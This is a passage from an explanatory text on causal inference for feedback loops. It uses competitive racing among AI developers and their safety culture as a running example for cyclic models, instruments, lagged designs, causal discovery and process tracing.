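| Held one unit higher in period 1 only | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |

A study that ended after two periods would give the same answer in all three rows. The last row fluctuates because the example has no arrow from culture in one period to culture in the next. Real culture carries over between periods, and adding that arrow would smooth the numbers.

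Researchers disagree about how far this treatment replaces loops. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, argues that in physical systems, where influence takes time to travel, a cycle among variables at a single instant is an artefact of leaving time out. He doesn't claim that models with cycles are mathematically illegitimate. Economists had a similar argument in the 1950s. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) recounts how critics of simultaneous equations came to regard them as "shortcut" descriptions of a step-by-step process.

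The shortcut is accurate only under certain conditions. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) describes the usual reading, in which outside influences stay fixed until the system settles. Richardson and Robins cite a 1970 result by Franklin Fisher that makes this precise for linear models. The equations of a loop describe averages over time, provided the system settles very fast compared with the interval between observations.

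It is plausible that a wheat market is near its resting state, but much less so for safety culture. With a loop gain of 0.4 and both variables fading at a rate of 1 per year, the slowest part of a disturbance takes about six years to shrink by nine-tenths. Funding and law change faster than that, so a survey taken in any one year would catch most markets still moving toward a resting point that had already shifted. In *Equilibrium Causal Models*, Ryan and Dablander (2025) reach a matching conclusion for psychology, where researchers often measure people only once. Such data can in principle reveal long-term effects in a system with loops, but only if the measurements capture its resting state.

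Unrolling has drawbacks. Ten years of quarterly data on two variables require 80 nodes. It also requires choosing the length of a period, and if the period is longer than the real delays, racing and culture affect each other within the same period and the cycle returns. Most importantly, unrolling requires repeated measurements, and lagged data have their own problems.

### Keeping the cycle

The other treatment keeps one node per variable and allows the cycle. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and outside influences. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. The two equations for racing and safety culture already form such a model.

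A structural causal model without cycles always has exactly one solution, because its equations can be solved in causal order. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, prove that this and several other convenient properties can fail when cycles are allowed. Their simplest example has two variables, with x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁. Any pair of equal numbers is a solution, but if the first equation is changed to x₁ = x₂ + 1, there is no solution.

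The same thing happens to racing and safety culture when b and d are both 1, because the equations become R + S = u and R + S = v. If u and v differ, no levels of racing and culture satisfy both equations, and if they are equal, infinitely many do. Saturation can also produce several solutions, as in the earlier example with a mild and an intense state. The model then doesn't determine what the data should look like, because that depends on which state each market started near.

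An intervention can also make solvable equations unsolvable. In another example from Bongers and colleagues, two variables reinforce each other with a gain of exactly 1, and a third variable cancels one of the two effects. Fixing the third variable removes the cancellation, and the equations no longer have a solution. Fixing one of the other two as well makes them solvable again.

Unique solvability restores good behaviour. A model is uniquely solvable for a group of its variables if the group's equations have exactly one solution, whatever values the other variables take and for almost any outside influences. If this holds for all the variables together, the model implies a single distribution of the data. Bongers and colleagues call a model *simple* if it is uniquely solvable for every group of its variables. In a simple model, every intervention has a well-defined result, one can drop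 unmeasured variables without changing the causal predictions for the rest, and the arrows have their intuitive causal meaning. All acyclic models are simple. The model of racing and safety culture is simple whenever bd is not 1.

This guarantee does not mean that the system will ever reach the solution. In the earlier case with b = 1 and d = 1.2, a weak regulatory response kept racing and safety culture from running away. That model is also simple. If a government froze regulation at its current level, the equations would still have exactly one solution, but with a gain of 1.2 the market would move away from it. Anyone using a cyclic model to predict the result of a policy needs to check stability separately, both with and without the policy.

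*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2020) proves that structural causal models can't fully describe the causal behaviour of every dynamical system at rest. Richardson and Robins give an example in which merchants raise the price whenever demand exceeds supply. Once the market settles, the merchants' behaviour is reflected only in the condition that demand equals supply. The price then has no equation of its own, which a structural causal model requires.

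### The case for cycles in physiology

Argolo (2026), in *Feedback loops and circular causality*, argues that medicine needs diagrams with cycles because the body stays alive through feedback. The stress hormone cortisol, for instance, inhibits its own production. Researchers who insist on acyclic graphs can shrink the whole cycle into a single node or unroll it over time. Argolo objects that the first method loses what happens inside the cycle, while the second can become endlessly complicated and obscure the simple repeating cycle.

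He describes treatments as ways of repairing or replacing a loop. In type 1 diabetes, the body can no longer produce the insulin that lowers blood sugar, so the patient measures their blood sugar and injects insulin, which creates a new loop outside the body. To show that algorithms can recover such loops, he simulated a beating heart and a menstrual cycle and had a program reconstruct the network of influences from the simulated measurements.

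The argument is persuasive about description but weaker as a guide to measuring effects, because both simulated systems were already well understood, and Argolo himself says that acyclic graphs remain the right tool for identifying confounders and estimating effects where a one-way structure is a reasonable assumption. One of his examples also shows a limit of signed diagrams, since a single plus or minus on an arrow can't describe an effect that changes direction. For most of the menstrual cycle, oestrogen suppresses the hormone that triggers ovulation, but a sustained high level at mid-cycle causes a surge of that hormone.

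### What an arrow and a missing arrow claim

In both causal loop diagrams and acyclic graphs, an arrow means that if the cause had been different, the effect, or at least its likelihood, would have been different too. In a causal loop diagram, the arrow also shows the direction of change. The two kinds of diagram differ mainly in what people may conclude from missing arrows.

| | Causal loop diagram | Directed acyclic graph |
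|---|---|---|
| Node | A quantity that varies over time | A quantity at one time |
| Arrow | A direct effect with a definite sign | A direct effect of any sign or shape |
| Missing arrow | Often only that nobody thought the effect worth drawing | No direct effect at all |
| No common cause shown | Usually no claim | No common cause exists |
| Path back to the start | Feedback | Not allowed |

Leaving the arrow from safety culture to racing out of an acyclic graph is therefore a strong claim, because it sets b to exactly zero. An analyst who relies on that claim will report −1.04 as the effect of racing. In a causal loop diagram, the arrow may be missing because the workshop ran out of time. Pearl notes that leaving a variable out of an equation is a claim that experiments can refute, but he cites a survey of six econometrics textbooks in which none explained what justifies the omission.

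The arrows left out of an acyclic graph also make it testable. If racing affects safety culture only by cutting test time, and nothing else connects them, then racing and culture should be uncorrelated among markets with the same test time. A correlation there would show that the graph lacks an arrow, and an arrow from culture back to racing would produce such a correlation. But passing the test doesn't establish direction. Joffe and colleagues show that a chain, the same chain reversed, and a graph where the middle variable causes the other two all predict no correlation once the middle variable is held fixed.

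Joffe and colleagues advise drawing a doubtful link, because evidence can later show that its strength is zero, whereas a wrongly omitted link is harder to discover. This is good advice for an acyclic graph, where an arrow means only that there may be an effect. In a causal loop diagram, an arrow means that there is an effect with a particular sign, and adding one may create a loop, so a doubtful arrow needs a visible mark, such as a dashed line. Joffe and colleagues also warn against deleting links just because they are not statistically significant, since the sample may be too small. With a balancing loop, even a large sample may not help. When b and d are both 0.8 and the return arrow is a plus, an analyst with unlimited data would find no correlation between racing and safety culture, and might delete two real arrows.

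## Study designs that separate the two directions

A correlation between two variables can't show which one affects the other, so researchers need either something that changes one variable without directly changing the other, or a record of which changed first.

### Experiments

An experiment needs someone who can set one variable without directly changing anything else in the system. For example, a government could randomly choose half of the 200 AI markets and impose earlier release dates on them. The order would remove the arrow from culture to racing in those markets, so if the new dates raised racing by one unit, culture would end up 0.8 units lower there than in the other markets.

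Testing the return arrow requires a second experiment, in which someone sets safety culture and leaves developers free to choose their dates. Setting both variables in the same experiment would cut both arrows, so it could detect neither. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) notes that in systems with loops, some experiments neither detect an arrow nor show its direction.

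A regulator can order a company to hire safety staff but can't order its employees to care about safety. The imposed change may also differ from the change of interest. Igelström and colleagues call the relevant assumption consistency, meaning that each level of the cause must be defined well enough to have one outcome. For example, they note that the effects of unemployment may depend on why someone lost their job. Similarly, engineers who rush because a ministry told them to may blame the ministry and keep their standards, while engineers who rush to beat a rival may abandon theirs. Laboratory games can put people under controlled competitive pressure, but a game that lasts an afternoon is too short for an organisation's habits to erode.

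### Instruments and natural experiments

When researchers cannot set the level of racing themselves, an instrument can partly substitute for an experiment. It must noticeably change the level of racing, must not be affected by safety culture or share a cause with it, and must affect safety culture only through racing.

Suppose a foreign company unexpectedly releases a strong product in only some markets, adding one lasting unit of outside pressure there. As with the new investment in the earlier example, racing rises by 1.67 and culture falls by 1.33. Dividing the change in culture by the change in racing gives the true effect of racing on culture, −0.8. This works only because the release did not change v, the outside support for safety culture.

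Suppose the release also demoralises safety staff directly. They see the foreign product released untested and highly praised, and conclude that nobody values their work, even at firms that have no plans to hurry. If this lowers v by 0.3, the ratio is wrong.

| What the outside event does | Change in racing | Change in culture | Culture change ÷ racing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds pressure only | +1.67 | −1.33 | −0.80 |
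| Adds pressure and demoralises staff | +1.92 | −1.83 | −0.96 |
| The same, but racing has no effect on culture (d = 0) | +1.15 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Strengthens safety culture only | −0.83 | +1.67 | −2.00 |

The figure of −0.96 doesn't look suspicious, and data from more markets wouldn't correct it. A better check is to look at firms whose release dates are fixed by contract. If culture falls at those firms too, the release is affecting staff by some other route.

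The ratio also depends on when researchers measure it. If both variables fade at a rate of 1 per year, the ratio is −0.33 one year after the release, −0.63 after three years and −0.75 after six, because culture responds slowly. Researchers who measured after one year would find less than half of the true effect.

The last row of the table shows why the return arrow needs its own instrument. Suppose a court ruling makes directors liable for ignoring internal warnings, which adds one unit of outside support for safety culture. Dividing the change in racing by the change in culture gives −0.5, the true effect of culture on racing. Mistaking the ruling for an instrument for racing would mean dividing the other way, which gives −2. With a valid instrument for each arrow, the estimated loop gain is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, compared with 0.82 from the two regression slopes. Like the foreign release, the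 ruling can fail as an instrument. If it also leads lawyers to review every launch, and this directly reduces racing by 0.2 units, the estimated effect of culture on racing becomes −0.60.

Researchers often find instruments in natural experiments, where chance or an unrelated decision changes one variable. Joffe and colleagues describe a study of whether having more children keeps mothers out of work. Causation could also run the other way, because a woman who gets a promotion may decide against another child. The study used the sex of the first two children as an instrument for family size, because parents of two girls or two boys are more likely to want a third child, for reasons unrelated to the labour market. Researchers would need a different instrument to estimate how a career affects family size, one that affects careers but doesn't directly affect family plans.

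Comparing changes instead of levels makes a natural experiment more convincing. In another example from Joffe and colleagues, researchers measured air pollution and deaths in Dublin before and after a ban on coal, and compared the changes with those in the rest of Ireland, where the ban didn't apply. This comparison removes the effect of anything about Dublin that stayed the same throughout.

### A two-way case: sitting and body weight

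People who sit more tend to weigh more, and either could cause the other. Carrasquilla, García-Ureña and colleagues (2022) used genetic instruments to separate the two directions in *Mendelian randomization suggests a bidirectional, causal relationship between physical inactivity and adiposity*. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so people receive variants associated with higher weight or more sitting somewhat as if by lottery. The data came from 91,105 people who wore movement sensors for up to a week and 806,834 people with a recorded body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres).

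The main analysis supported both arrows. The effect of sitting time on BMI was 0.11 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.20), and the effect of BMI on sitting time was 0.13 (0.08 to 0.17). In everyday units, an extra hour of sitting per day raises BMI by about 0.14, or roughly 0.4 kilograms, and each extra point of BMI adds about 3.5 minutes of sitting per day.

These figures also give a rough loop gain, which the study doesn't calculate. An extra hour of sitting adds 0.14 points of BMI, which adds about half a minute of sitting, so the gain is around 0.01. Both arrows may be real, but this reinforcing loop amplifies changes very little.

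The arrow from weight to sitting is less secure than its narrow interval suggests. Carrasquilla and colleagues tried four other commonly used methods, each with 57 genetic variants. The estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.07, and two were negative. For vigorous exercise, the main analysis supported only the arrow from exercise to lower BMI. Genes that influence both traits explained the reverse association better than an effect of BMI on exercise did.

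The choice of genetic variants as instruments can change the sign of an estimated effect. *Genome-wide association study identifies 143 loci associated with 25 hydroxyvitamin D concentration* reports that a higher BMI lowers vitamin D, with an effect of −0.130, while vitamin D has no detectable effect on BMI. The analysis left out 137 variants that probably influence both traits by separate routes. Using only those variants gives estimates of +0.17 for the effect of BMI on vitamin D and −0.15 for the effect of vitamin D on BMI.

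Testing whether one variable affects another does not show whether the reverse is also true, even with good instruments. Richmond, Davey Smith and colleagues (2014) found in *Assessing Causality in the Association between Child Adiposity and Physical Activity Levels* that body fat makes children less active, but they could not rule out that inactivity also makes them fatter.

### Granger's test and its lags

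Lagged designs need repeated measurements of both variables, and they rely on causes coming before their effects. In the test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, an analyst predicts this year's safety culture from its own past, then adds past racing as a predictor. If the prediction improves, economists say that racing "Granger-causes" culture. The analyst then swaps the variables to test the arrow from culture to racing.

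One variable can help predict another without affecting it. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) gives the example of butter and cheese prices, which are both affected by milk prices. Cheese takes longer to make, so its price responds later. Without data on milk, butter prices would seem to drive cheese prices. The paper's practical remedy is to discard pairs of variables that each predict the other, which removes some false results but would also remove every genuine feedback loop.

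Using the wrong lag can reverse the apparent causal direction. Suppose racing follows a regular eight-year funding cycle and weakens safety culture exactly three years later, with no return arrow. An analyst who compares each year with the next would find no correlation between racing and the following year's safety culture, but a perfect positive correlation between safety culture and the following year's racing. Stronger safety culture would seem to increase racing, when in fact racing weakens safety culture. Granger's test with one-year lags does little better, because each variable improves the prediction of the other, so the single arrow looks like a loop.

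Measurement error can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose racing has a year-to-year correlation of 0.9, and culture depends only on the previous year's racing. Culture is measured perfectly, but half of the variance in the racing index is noise. Past culture then helps to predict future racing because it contains information about past racing that the noisy index has lost. With both variables standardized, the coefficient is −0.23 for the real effect of racing on culture and −0.48 for the nonexistent effect of culture on racing, so culture looks like the main cause because it is measured better.

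Anticipation can make an effect appear before its cause. If managers hear in March that a rival will launch in September, they may cut safety reviews in April. A study that measures racing by counting launches would find that safety culture weakened five months before racing increased, even though the expected race caused the cuts.

### Cross-lagged panels and stable differences

A cross-lagged panel model applies the same idea to many firms measured a few times each. The analyst predicts each firm's culture and racing from both variables in the previous year, then takes the effect of earlier racing on culture as one arrow and the effect of earlier culture on racing as the other.

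Lasting differences between firms can produce false cross effects. Suppose that racing and culture don't affect each other, but firms with cautious founders race less and have stronger cultures every year. Let half of the variance in each variable be stable and half random from year to year, with a correlation of −0.8 between the stable parts. The model then gives a cross effect of −0.24 in both directions, and an analyst would wrongly report two minus arrows, which form a reinforcing loop.

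Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that such stable differences can mislead researchers about whether an effect exists, which direction is stronger and what sign it has. Their correction gives every firm its own long-run level, called a random intercept, and uses only departures from that level to estimate the cross effects. Researchers can then test whether a firm that races harder than usual one year has a weaker culture than usual the next. In the example with cautious founders, both cross effects drop to zero.

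*Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* supports the correction with simulations in which the uncorrected model was very likely to find effects that didn't exist, and sometimes underestimated real ones. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports that some psychologists still defend the uncorrected model on the grounds that many theories are about longer-lasting differences. That objection matters for racing because, if ten years of constant pressure have worn a firm's culture down to a low level, the random intercept absorbs the damage and the analyst doesn't see it. The correction also doesn't remove common causes that change over time, such as a funding crisis.

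### Convergent cross mapping

Granger's test assumes that an analyst can remove the information about a cause by leaving that variable out. This assumption fails in systems such as a lake or a fishery, where the history of the prey already contains traces of the predator. *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) introduced a test that uses such traces, called convergent cross mapping. If weather affects fish, the record of fish numbers contains traces of the weather, so an analyst can use it to estimate past weather. The analyst can't estimate fish numbers from the weather record in the same way, because fish don't affect the weather.

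To test whether X affects Y with convergent cross mapping, the analyst describes each moment by a short run of Y's recent values. For each moment, they find other times when Y had a similar run, average the values of X at those times, and compare the result with the actual X. If X affects Y, these estimates should improve as the record gets longer, which is why the method is called "convergent". When two variables affect each other, each can be estimated from the other in this way.

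Convergent cross mapping can detect links that correlation misses. Sugihara and colleagues simulated two species that affect each other, yet the correlation between them over 1,000 steps was only 0.005. In real data on a microscopic predator and its prey, they found that each affected the other, and that the predator had the stronger effect. The numbers of Californian sardines and anchovies had tended to move in opposite directions, but they found no effect of either fish on the other. They did find that sea temperature affected both.

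The method needs a long record from a system with strong internal dynamics and little noise. If one variable drives another very strongly, the two become synchronised and causation seems to run both ways. Cobey and Baskerville (2016), in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, tested the method on two simulated strains of a disease. With the original criterion and 1,000 years of monthly data, it always detected a nonexistent effect of one strain on the other. A stricter criterion worked much better, except when one strain's transmission rate drifted from 0.30 to 0.32 over a century. In 100 simulations with this drift, the method missed the real effect 29 times and reported a false one 44 times.

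Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026), in *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, compared several methods on simulated outbreaks of two respiratory viruses resembling influenza and RSV, with ten years of weekly data per simulation. When the viruses did affect each other, Granger's test detected it 81 percent of the time and cross mapping 72 percent. When they didn't, both methods still reported an effect about two-thirds of the time, probably in large part because the viruses shared a winter season. A simpler regression that accounted for the season gave far fewer false positives, but it can't show the direction of an effect.

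### Algorithms for causal discovery

Causal discovery algorithms search for the causal diagrams that fit a dataset. They need many variables measured on many cases, along with assumptions about how causal relationships show up in the data. One common kind starts by linking every pair of variables, removes a link if the pair is unrelated once some other variables are held fixed, and then works out directions from the pattern that remains.

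Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery In The Presence Of Cycles*, proved that a well-known algorithm of this kind, designed for diagrams without loops, still gives correct output for a broad class of systems with loops. However, it doesn't determine the direction of any link inside a loop. If we add funding, which affects racing, and legal duties, which affect safety culture, to the running example, the algorithm would find that neither racing nor culture causes funding or legal duties, and that racing and culture might form a loop. It would also link funding to culture and legal duties to racing, leaving open whether those effects are direct. Funding can serve as an instrument if it affects culture only through racing, but the algorithm can't establish that, so the evidence must come from elsewhere.

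The shape of the data sometimes reveals more. Suppose that funding and law usually change little but occasionally jump. On a graph of culture against racing, markets with a jump in funding lie along a line with a slope of −0.8, and markets with a jump in legal support lie along a line with a slope of −2. If the outside influences followed a bell curve, the points would form a single oval cloud. An algorithm can find both lines, but it can't determine which influence produced which. Two diagrams therefore remain possible, the true loop with a gain of 0.4 and the rearranged version from earlier with a gain of 2.5. Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, describe the general result that the remaining diagrams differ only inside their feedback loops.

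If we assume that the system settles, the loop with a gain of 0.4 must be the right one, provided that no two loops overlap. Under further conditions, the method in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and Spence, 2025) can also allow for hidden common causes. But most diagrams of risk have overlapping loops. For example, the loop through safety culture and the loop through regulation both contain racing. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) describes a method for overlapping loops, but it requires every loop to contain a variable with its own known instrument, so somebody still has to find an outside influence.

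### Few firms, no repeats and poor measures

Catastrophic risks offer very little of the data these designs need. Suppose five companies develop the most advanced AI, and safety culture weakens at all five after a surprise release. If each company's culture were independently as likely to strengthen as to weaken, all five would weaken by chance one time in 32. But their staff read the same news and the companies hire from the same pool of people, so the five may amount to a single observation.

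A catastrophe that has never happened provides no data on its causes. Researchers can still study the two arrows between racing and culture, because releases, skipped tests and resignations happen every year. Near misses are a problematic substitute for the catastrophe because people report more of them when the safety culture is good, so a rising count could mean that culture is improving.

These designs are more useful here as guides to what to observe. Joffe and colleagues recommend using a causal diagram to plan data collection and find gaps in the evidence, even when some of the diagram's links are conjectures. Igelström and colleagues suggest describing a "target trial", the experiment researchers would run if they could. If nobody can say what such a trial would change, the variable is probably too vague to have an arrow.

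| Idea to borrow | Racing → safety culture | Safety culture → racing |
|---|---|---|
| Target trial | Which release would move, and by how many months? | Which check would someone add or remove? |
| Instrument | A rival's release that nobody expected | A safety chief who leaves because of illness |
| Check on the instrument | Did morale also fall where dates couldn't move? | Did the departure delay the release in some other way? |
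| Lags | When managers heard of the rival's plans, and when they dropped each test | When the check lapsed, when the firm released, and when rivals changed their plans |
| Stable differences | The same firm before and after | The same rivals before and after |

Researchers can get much of this evidence only if they start collecting data early. For example, a surprise release can show how racing affects safety culture only if someone measured that culture beforehand, using the same questions they ask afterwards.

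## Judging an arrow by interviews, documents and case histories

Few risks have enough data for statistical designs, so most arrows in published causal loop diagrams come from interviews, workshops and documents. These sources mainly record what people believe about causes. People inside a system often know things about it that no dataset contains, but someone still has to judge whether each arrow is right.

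### What interviews and workshops record

*Long drives and red tape* (Kenzie, Patzel and colleagues, 2022) maps why veterans in the rural north-western United States struggle to get primary care. It draws on interviews with 41 people: 13 veterans, 12 officers who help veterans claim benefits, and 16 clinicians and staff, three of whom worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). An analyst marked every passage in the veterans' transcripts that described a cause and turned each one into a signed arrow. One such passage described staff turnover at the VA making veterans less satisfied with their care. The team then added arrows from summaries of the other interviews. The finished diagram has 94 variables, 144 arrows and 121 feedback loops.

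Kenzie and colleagues describe their arrows as hypothesised, assumed or believed, and write that the word "causal" here "does not imply formal causal inference". They also recorded which groups of informants supported each arrow and tagged the arrows that the modelling team had added, so a reader can tell an arrow that both veterans and clinic staff described from one that only an analyst inferred.

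Veterans and benefits officers gave nearly identical accounts, but the officers probably learn much of what they know from veterans, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Ten of the thirteen people who then discussed the draft had already given interviews. They were well placed to notice if the analyst had misread them, but unlikely to notice a mistake they all shared.

In *Adopting a systems-thinking approach to optimise dietary and exercise referral practices*, Joseph, Hart and colleagues (2024) used a one-day workshop instead. Twenty-seven people, most of them health professionals, drew maps of what affects whether Australian cancer survivors get referred to dietitians and exercise specialists, without considering how strong any effect was. The researchers merged the groups' maps into one diagram and validated it in their own team meetings. In both studies, the researchers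 validated the diagram by asking people whether they agreed with it.

### Turning text into arrows

One advantage of documents over interviews is that nobody wrote them to answer a researcher's question. *Building confidence in causal maps generated from purposive text data* (Kim and Andersen, 2012) uses verbatim transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its method borrows from grounded theory, in which social scientists build a theory from raw text instead of starting with one. A coder notes each cause in the text, its effect and the sign of the link, then joins these fragments into a map.

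Readers can trace an arrow back to a passage and disagree with the coder, which they can't do when a modeller draws the diagram from general impressions. But the map shows what the committee thought. Kim (2009) developed such a mapping method in *Qualitative mapping for understanding the collective judgment building process* to study how the committee's members form a shared judgment, and it suits that purpose better than finding out how the economy works. Committee members also argue for the decision they want, so they may leave out causes that don't help their case.

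Bates, Newberry and colleagues (2025), in *How can health be further integrated in urban development policymaking*, adapted the method to interviews with 37 British officials and policy advisers. One researcher extracted causal links from written summaries of the interviews. The team then merged variables with similar meanings, revised the diagram repeatedly and attached supporting extracts to each variable. Two more co-authors, both with expertise in government, then reviewed the diagram.

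An example from Bates and colleagues shows how easily coding can create a causal direction. In the summary, a lack of responsibility for health outside the health department "was linked to the siloed nature of government work". The coder made responsibility the cause and siloed working the effect, with a minus sign, meaning that departments with more responsibility for health work less in isolation. But "was linked to" does not specify a direction. The reverse arrow fits at least as well, because departments that work in isolation may never take on health as a responsibility. Elsewhere in the paper, Bates and colleagues present diffuse responsibility as a consequence of silos.

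A simple safeguard is to write the speaker's own verb beside each arrow. "Led to" and "made us" indicate a direction, but "linked to" and "goes with" don't, so a coder who adds a direction to them should mark it as a guess. The supporting quotation also has to be about the causal link itself. An official who complains that departments never talk to each other has confirmed that silos exist, but not what causes them or what they cause.

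### Interviews that look for mistakes

Modellers had long agreed that experts' judgment was important for testing a model, but Luna-Reyes, Diker and Andersen (2005), in *Interviewing as a Strategy for the Assessment of System Dynamics Models*, found that they had few well-developed ways to use it. Andersen, Luna-Reyes and colleagues (2012), in *The disconfirmatory interview as a strategy for the assessment of system dynamics*, reported the same problem with interviews and other qualitative data, which modellers mostly used to gather knowledge while designing a model. The disconfirmatory interview takes place later, once there is a model to criticise, and the interviewer looks for reasons to reject it.

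Suppose a diagram has an arrow from racing to safety culture, and an interviewer asks a safety engineer whether pressure from rivals weakens safety at the company. Most engineers could think of an example and would say yes. A disconfirming interviewer would instead ask for a launch where the pressure was intense but testing got longer, or for a time when reviews lapsed although no rival was close. Either example would give the interviewer a specific event to look up, and an engineer who can't think of one has at least searched for a counterexample.

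### Questions to ask about one arrow

The arrow from responsibility for health to siloed working is a good one to practise on, because both directions sound reasonable.

The first step in judging an arrow is to describe its mechanism, naming the people and what each of them does. For example, if ministers give the transport department a duty to protect health, its officials need to know how traffic affects asthma, so they call colleagues in the health department, and the calls turn into regular meetings. Someone who can't fill in steps like these may have drawn an arrow for what is only a correlation.

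The analyst then dates each step. The meetings should begin after officials learn of the duty, and they may learn of it some time before it takes legal effect.

The counterfactual question is whether the meetings would have started without the duty. A new minister with a background in medicine might have insisted on them. Evidence can come from a similar department that didn't receive the duty, or from what the transport department was already planning.

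A common cause could produce the link even if neither arrow is correct. One official told Bates and colleagues that government is siloed because it divides ministers by portfolio. The same division could explain why transport officials don't think of asthma as their job. If so, giving them responsibility for health might leave the silos as they were.

The last step is to ask the same questions about the reverse arrow. Officials who never meet health experts may not realise how much their roads affect asthma, so nobody suggests that the department take responsibility for health. In that case the silos come first, and the counterfactual is whether a merged department would have taken on that responsibility. If the answers support both directions, the diagram needs two arrows, each with its own evidence. A single arrow is a guess if nobody can think of evidence that would favour one direction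 over the other.

Researchers who draw acyclic graphs have little more guidance on what to base their arrows on. For *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024) searched for instructions on building such graphs and found eleven papers and other resources. These hardly discussed how to use knowledge of the subject, and only one explained how to search the literature for it.

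### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim by checking a single case for the traces its mechanism should have left. Political scientists use it for events such as wars and revolutions, which are too rare and too different from one another for most statistical methods. The analyst writes down the claim and its most serious rival, works out what evidence should exist in letters, minutes or people's memories if each were true, and then looks for that evidence.

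Suppose a company cancelled an outside safety review in April, a month before a competitor's launch. The claim is that pressure from the launch led managers to cancel it. The rival explanation is that the company was short of money and would have cancelled the review anyway.

A hoop test looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. For example, if managers cancelled the review because of the launch, they must have known about the launch beforehand. If they didn't, the claim is very doubtful. Evidence that they knew supports the claim only slightly, because managers who were only trying to save money would probably have known about the launch too.

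A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as a memo in which the chief executive orders staff to drop the review to beat the competitor's date. Few executives would put that in writing, so failing to find the memo is only weak evidence against the claim.

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change someone's mind. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds, and that a search would find the memo with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.03 if it is false. If the memo turns up, belief in the claim rises to

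0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.91.

If it doesn't, the two probabilities become 0.7 and 0.97, and belief falls only to 0.42.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named these tests and two others, the straw in the wind and the doubly decisive test. A straw in the wind is evidence that is slightly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A doubly decisive test changes belief a lot whatever the result. The table starts from even odds, and its probabilities are only illustrations.

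| Test | Chance of finding the trace if the claim is true | If it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The result is only as reliable as the probabilities used, and the one most worth questioning for the memo is 0.03. An executive who cut the review to save money might blame a competitor because that sounds better to investors. If that possibility raises the 0.03 to 0.10, finding the memo gives a belief of 0.75. The result also depends on the starting belief. With the original figures, someone who initially gave the claim a one in ten chance of being true would end up at 0.53.

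A second memo as strong as the first would raise belief from 0.91 to 0.99, but only if its author wrote it independently. A copy of the first memo made in another office would leave belief at 0.91.

How much a failed search should lower belief also depends on where people looked. If the analyst could read only half of the company's files, the chances of finding the memo drop to 0.15 and 0.015, and an unsuccessful search leaves belief at 0.46.

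The same calculation shows why it is worth asking experts to disagree. Suppose an expert objects to a wrong arrow 30 percent of the time and to a right one 10 percent of the time. If the arrow is initially as likely to be right as wrong, one expert who raises no objection increases the probability that it is right to 0.56, and three independent experts who raise none increase it to 0.68. An objection from one expert lowers it from even odds to 0.25.

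### From one case to a loop

The memo supports only the arrow from racing to safety culture. To support the return arrow, the analyst would need evidence from the competitor, such as a planning document in which managers note the early release and move their own release date.

A loop exists only if all its arrows do. The loop between two companies described earlier, in which each one's release puts pressure on the other, has six arrows. If we are 90% confident in each arrow and the evidence for each is independent, our confidence in the whole loop should be about 53%. People who find every step of a story convincing can easily overlook this drop in confidence.

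Process tracing also doesn't measure strength. Even if a competitor's launch plainly caused one cancelled review, the company's culture may have hardly changed.

The choice of cases can mislead too. Poppe and colleagues give the example of studies that recruit older people in care homes. Residents are often there because they have a poor memory or are physically inactive, so those who are active often have a poor memory. Activity then seems to go with a worse memory among residents, even if it doesn't in the wider population.

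Accident histories can have the same flaw. Suppose that racing and weak safety culture are independent, that each is present at half of all companies, and that accidents happen only at companies with at least one of the two, equally often whether they have one or both. Among companies that had accidents, all of those that weren't racing have a weak safety culture, but only half of those that were racing do. Someone who read only accident reports would conclude that racing goes with a better safety culture. They would also need histories of companies that had no accident, including some that were racing or had a weak safety culture and some with neither problem. Those histories are harder to find because successful launches don't lead to inquiries.

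### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965, the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, is causal. He didn't intend them as a checklist and thought none could settle the matter alone. People still use them widely when they can't run an experiment.

Hill knew that a disease might change a patient's diet as well as the other way round. But most of his considerations help to distinguish a causal link from a coincidence or a common cause, and they are less useful when two variables affect each other.

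| Consideration | Question | When causes run both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Weaker, because both arrows contribute to it and a balancing loop can hide it |
| Consistency | Do studies in different places find it? | Weaker, because the same loop can produce the same error everywhere |
| Specificity | Does the cause have one particular effect? | Weaker, because a change spreads to everything on the loop |
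| Temporality | Does the cause come first? | Holds for a dated event, but over several years each variable comes before the other |
| Gradient | Does more of the cause go with more of the effect? | Weaker, because the reverse arrow gives a gradient too |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Often satisfied in both directions |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else people know? | Often satisfied in both directions |
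| Experiment | Does changing the cause change the effect? | Holds if the change acts on only one of the variables |
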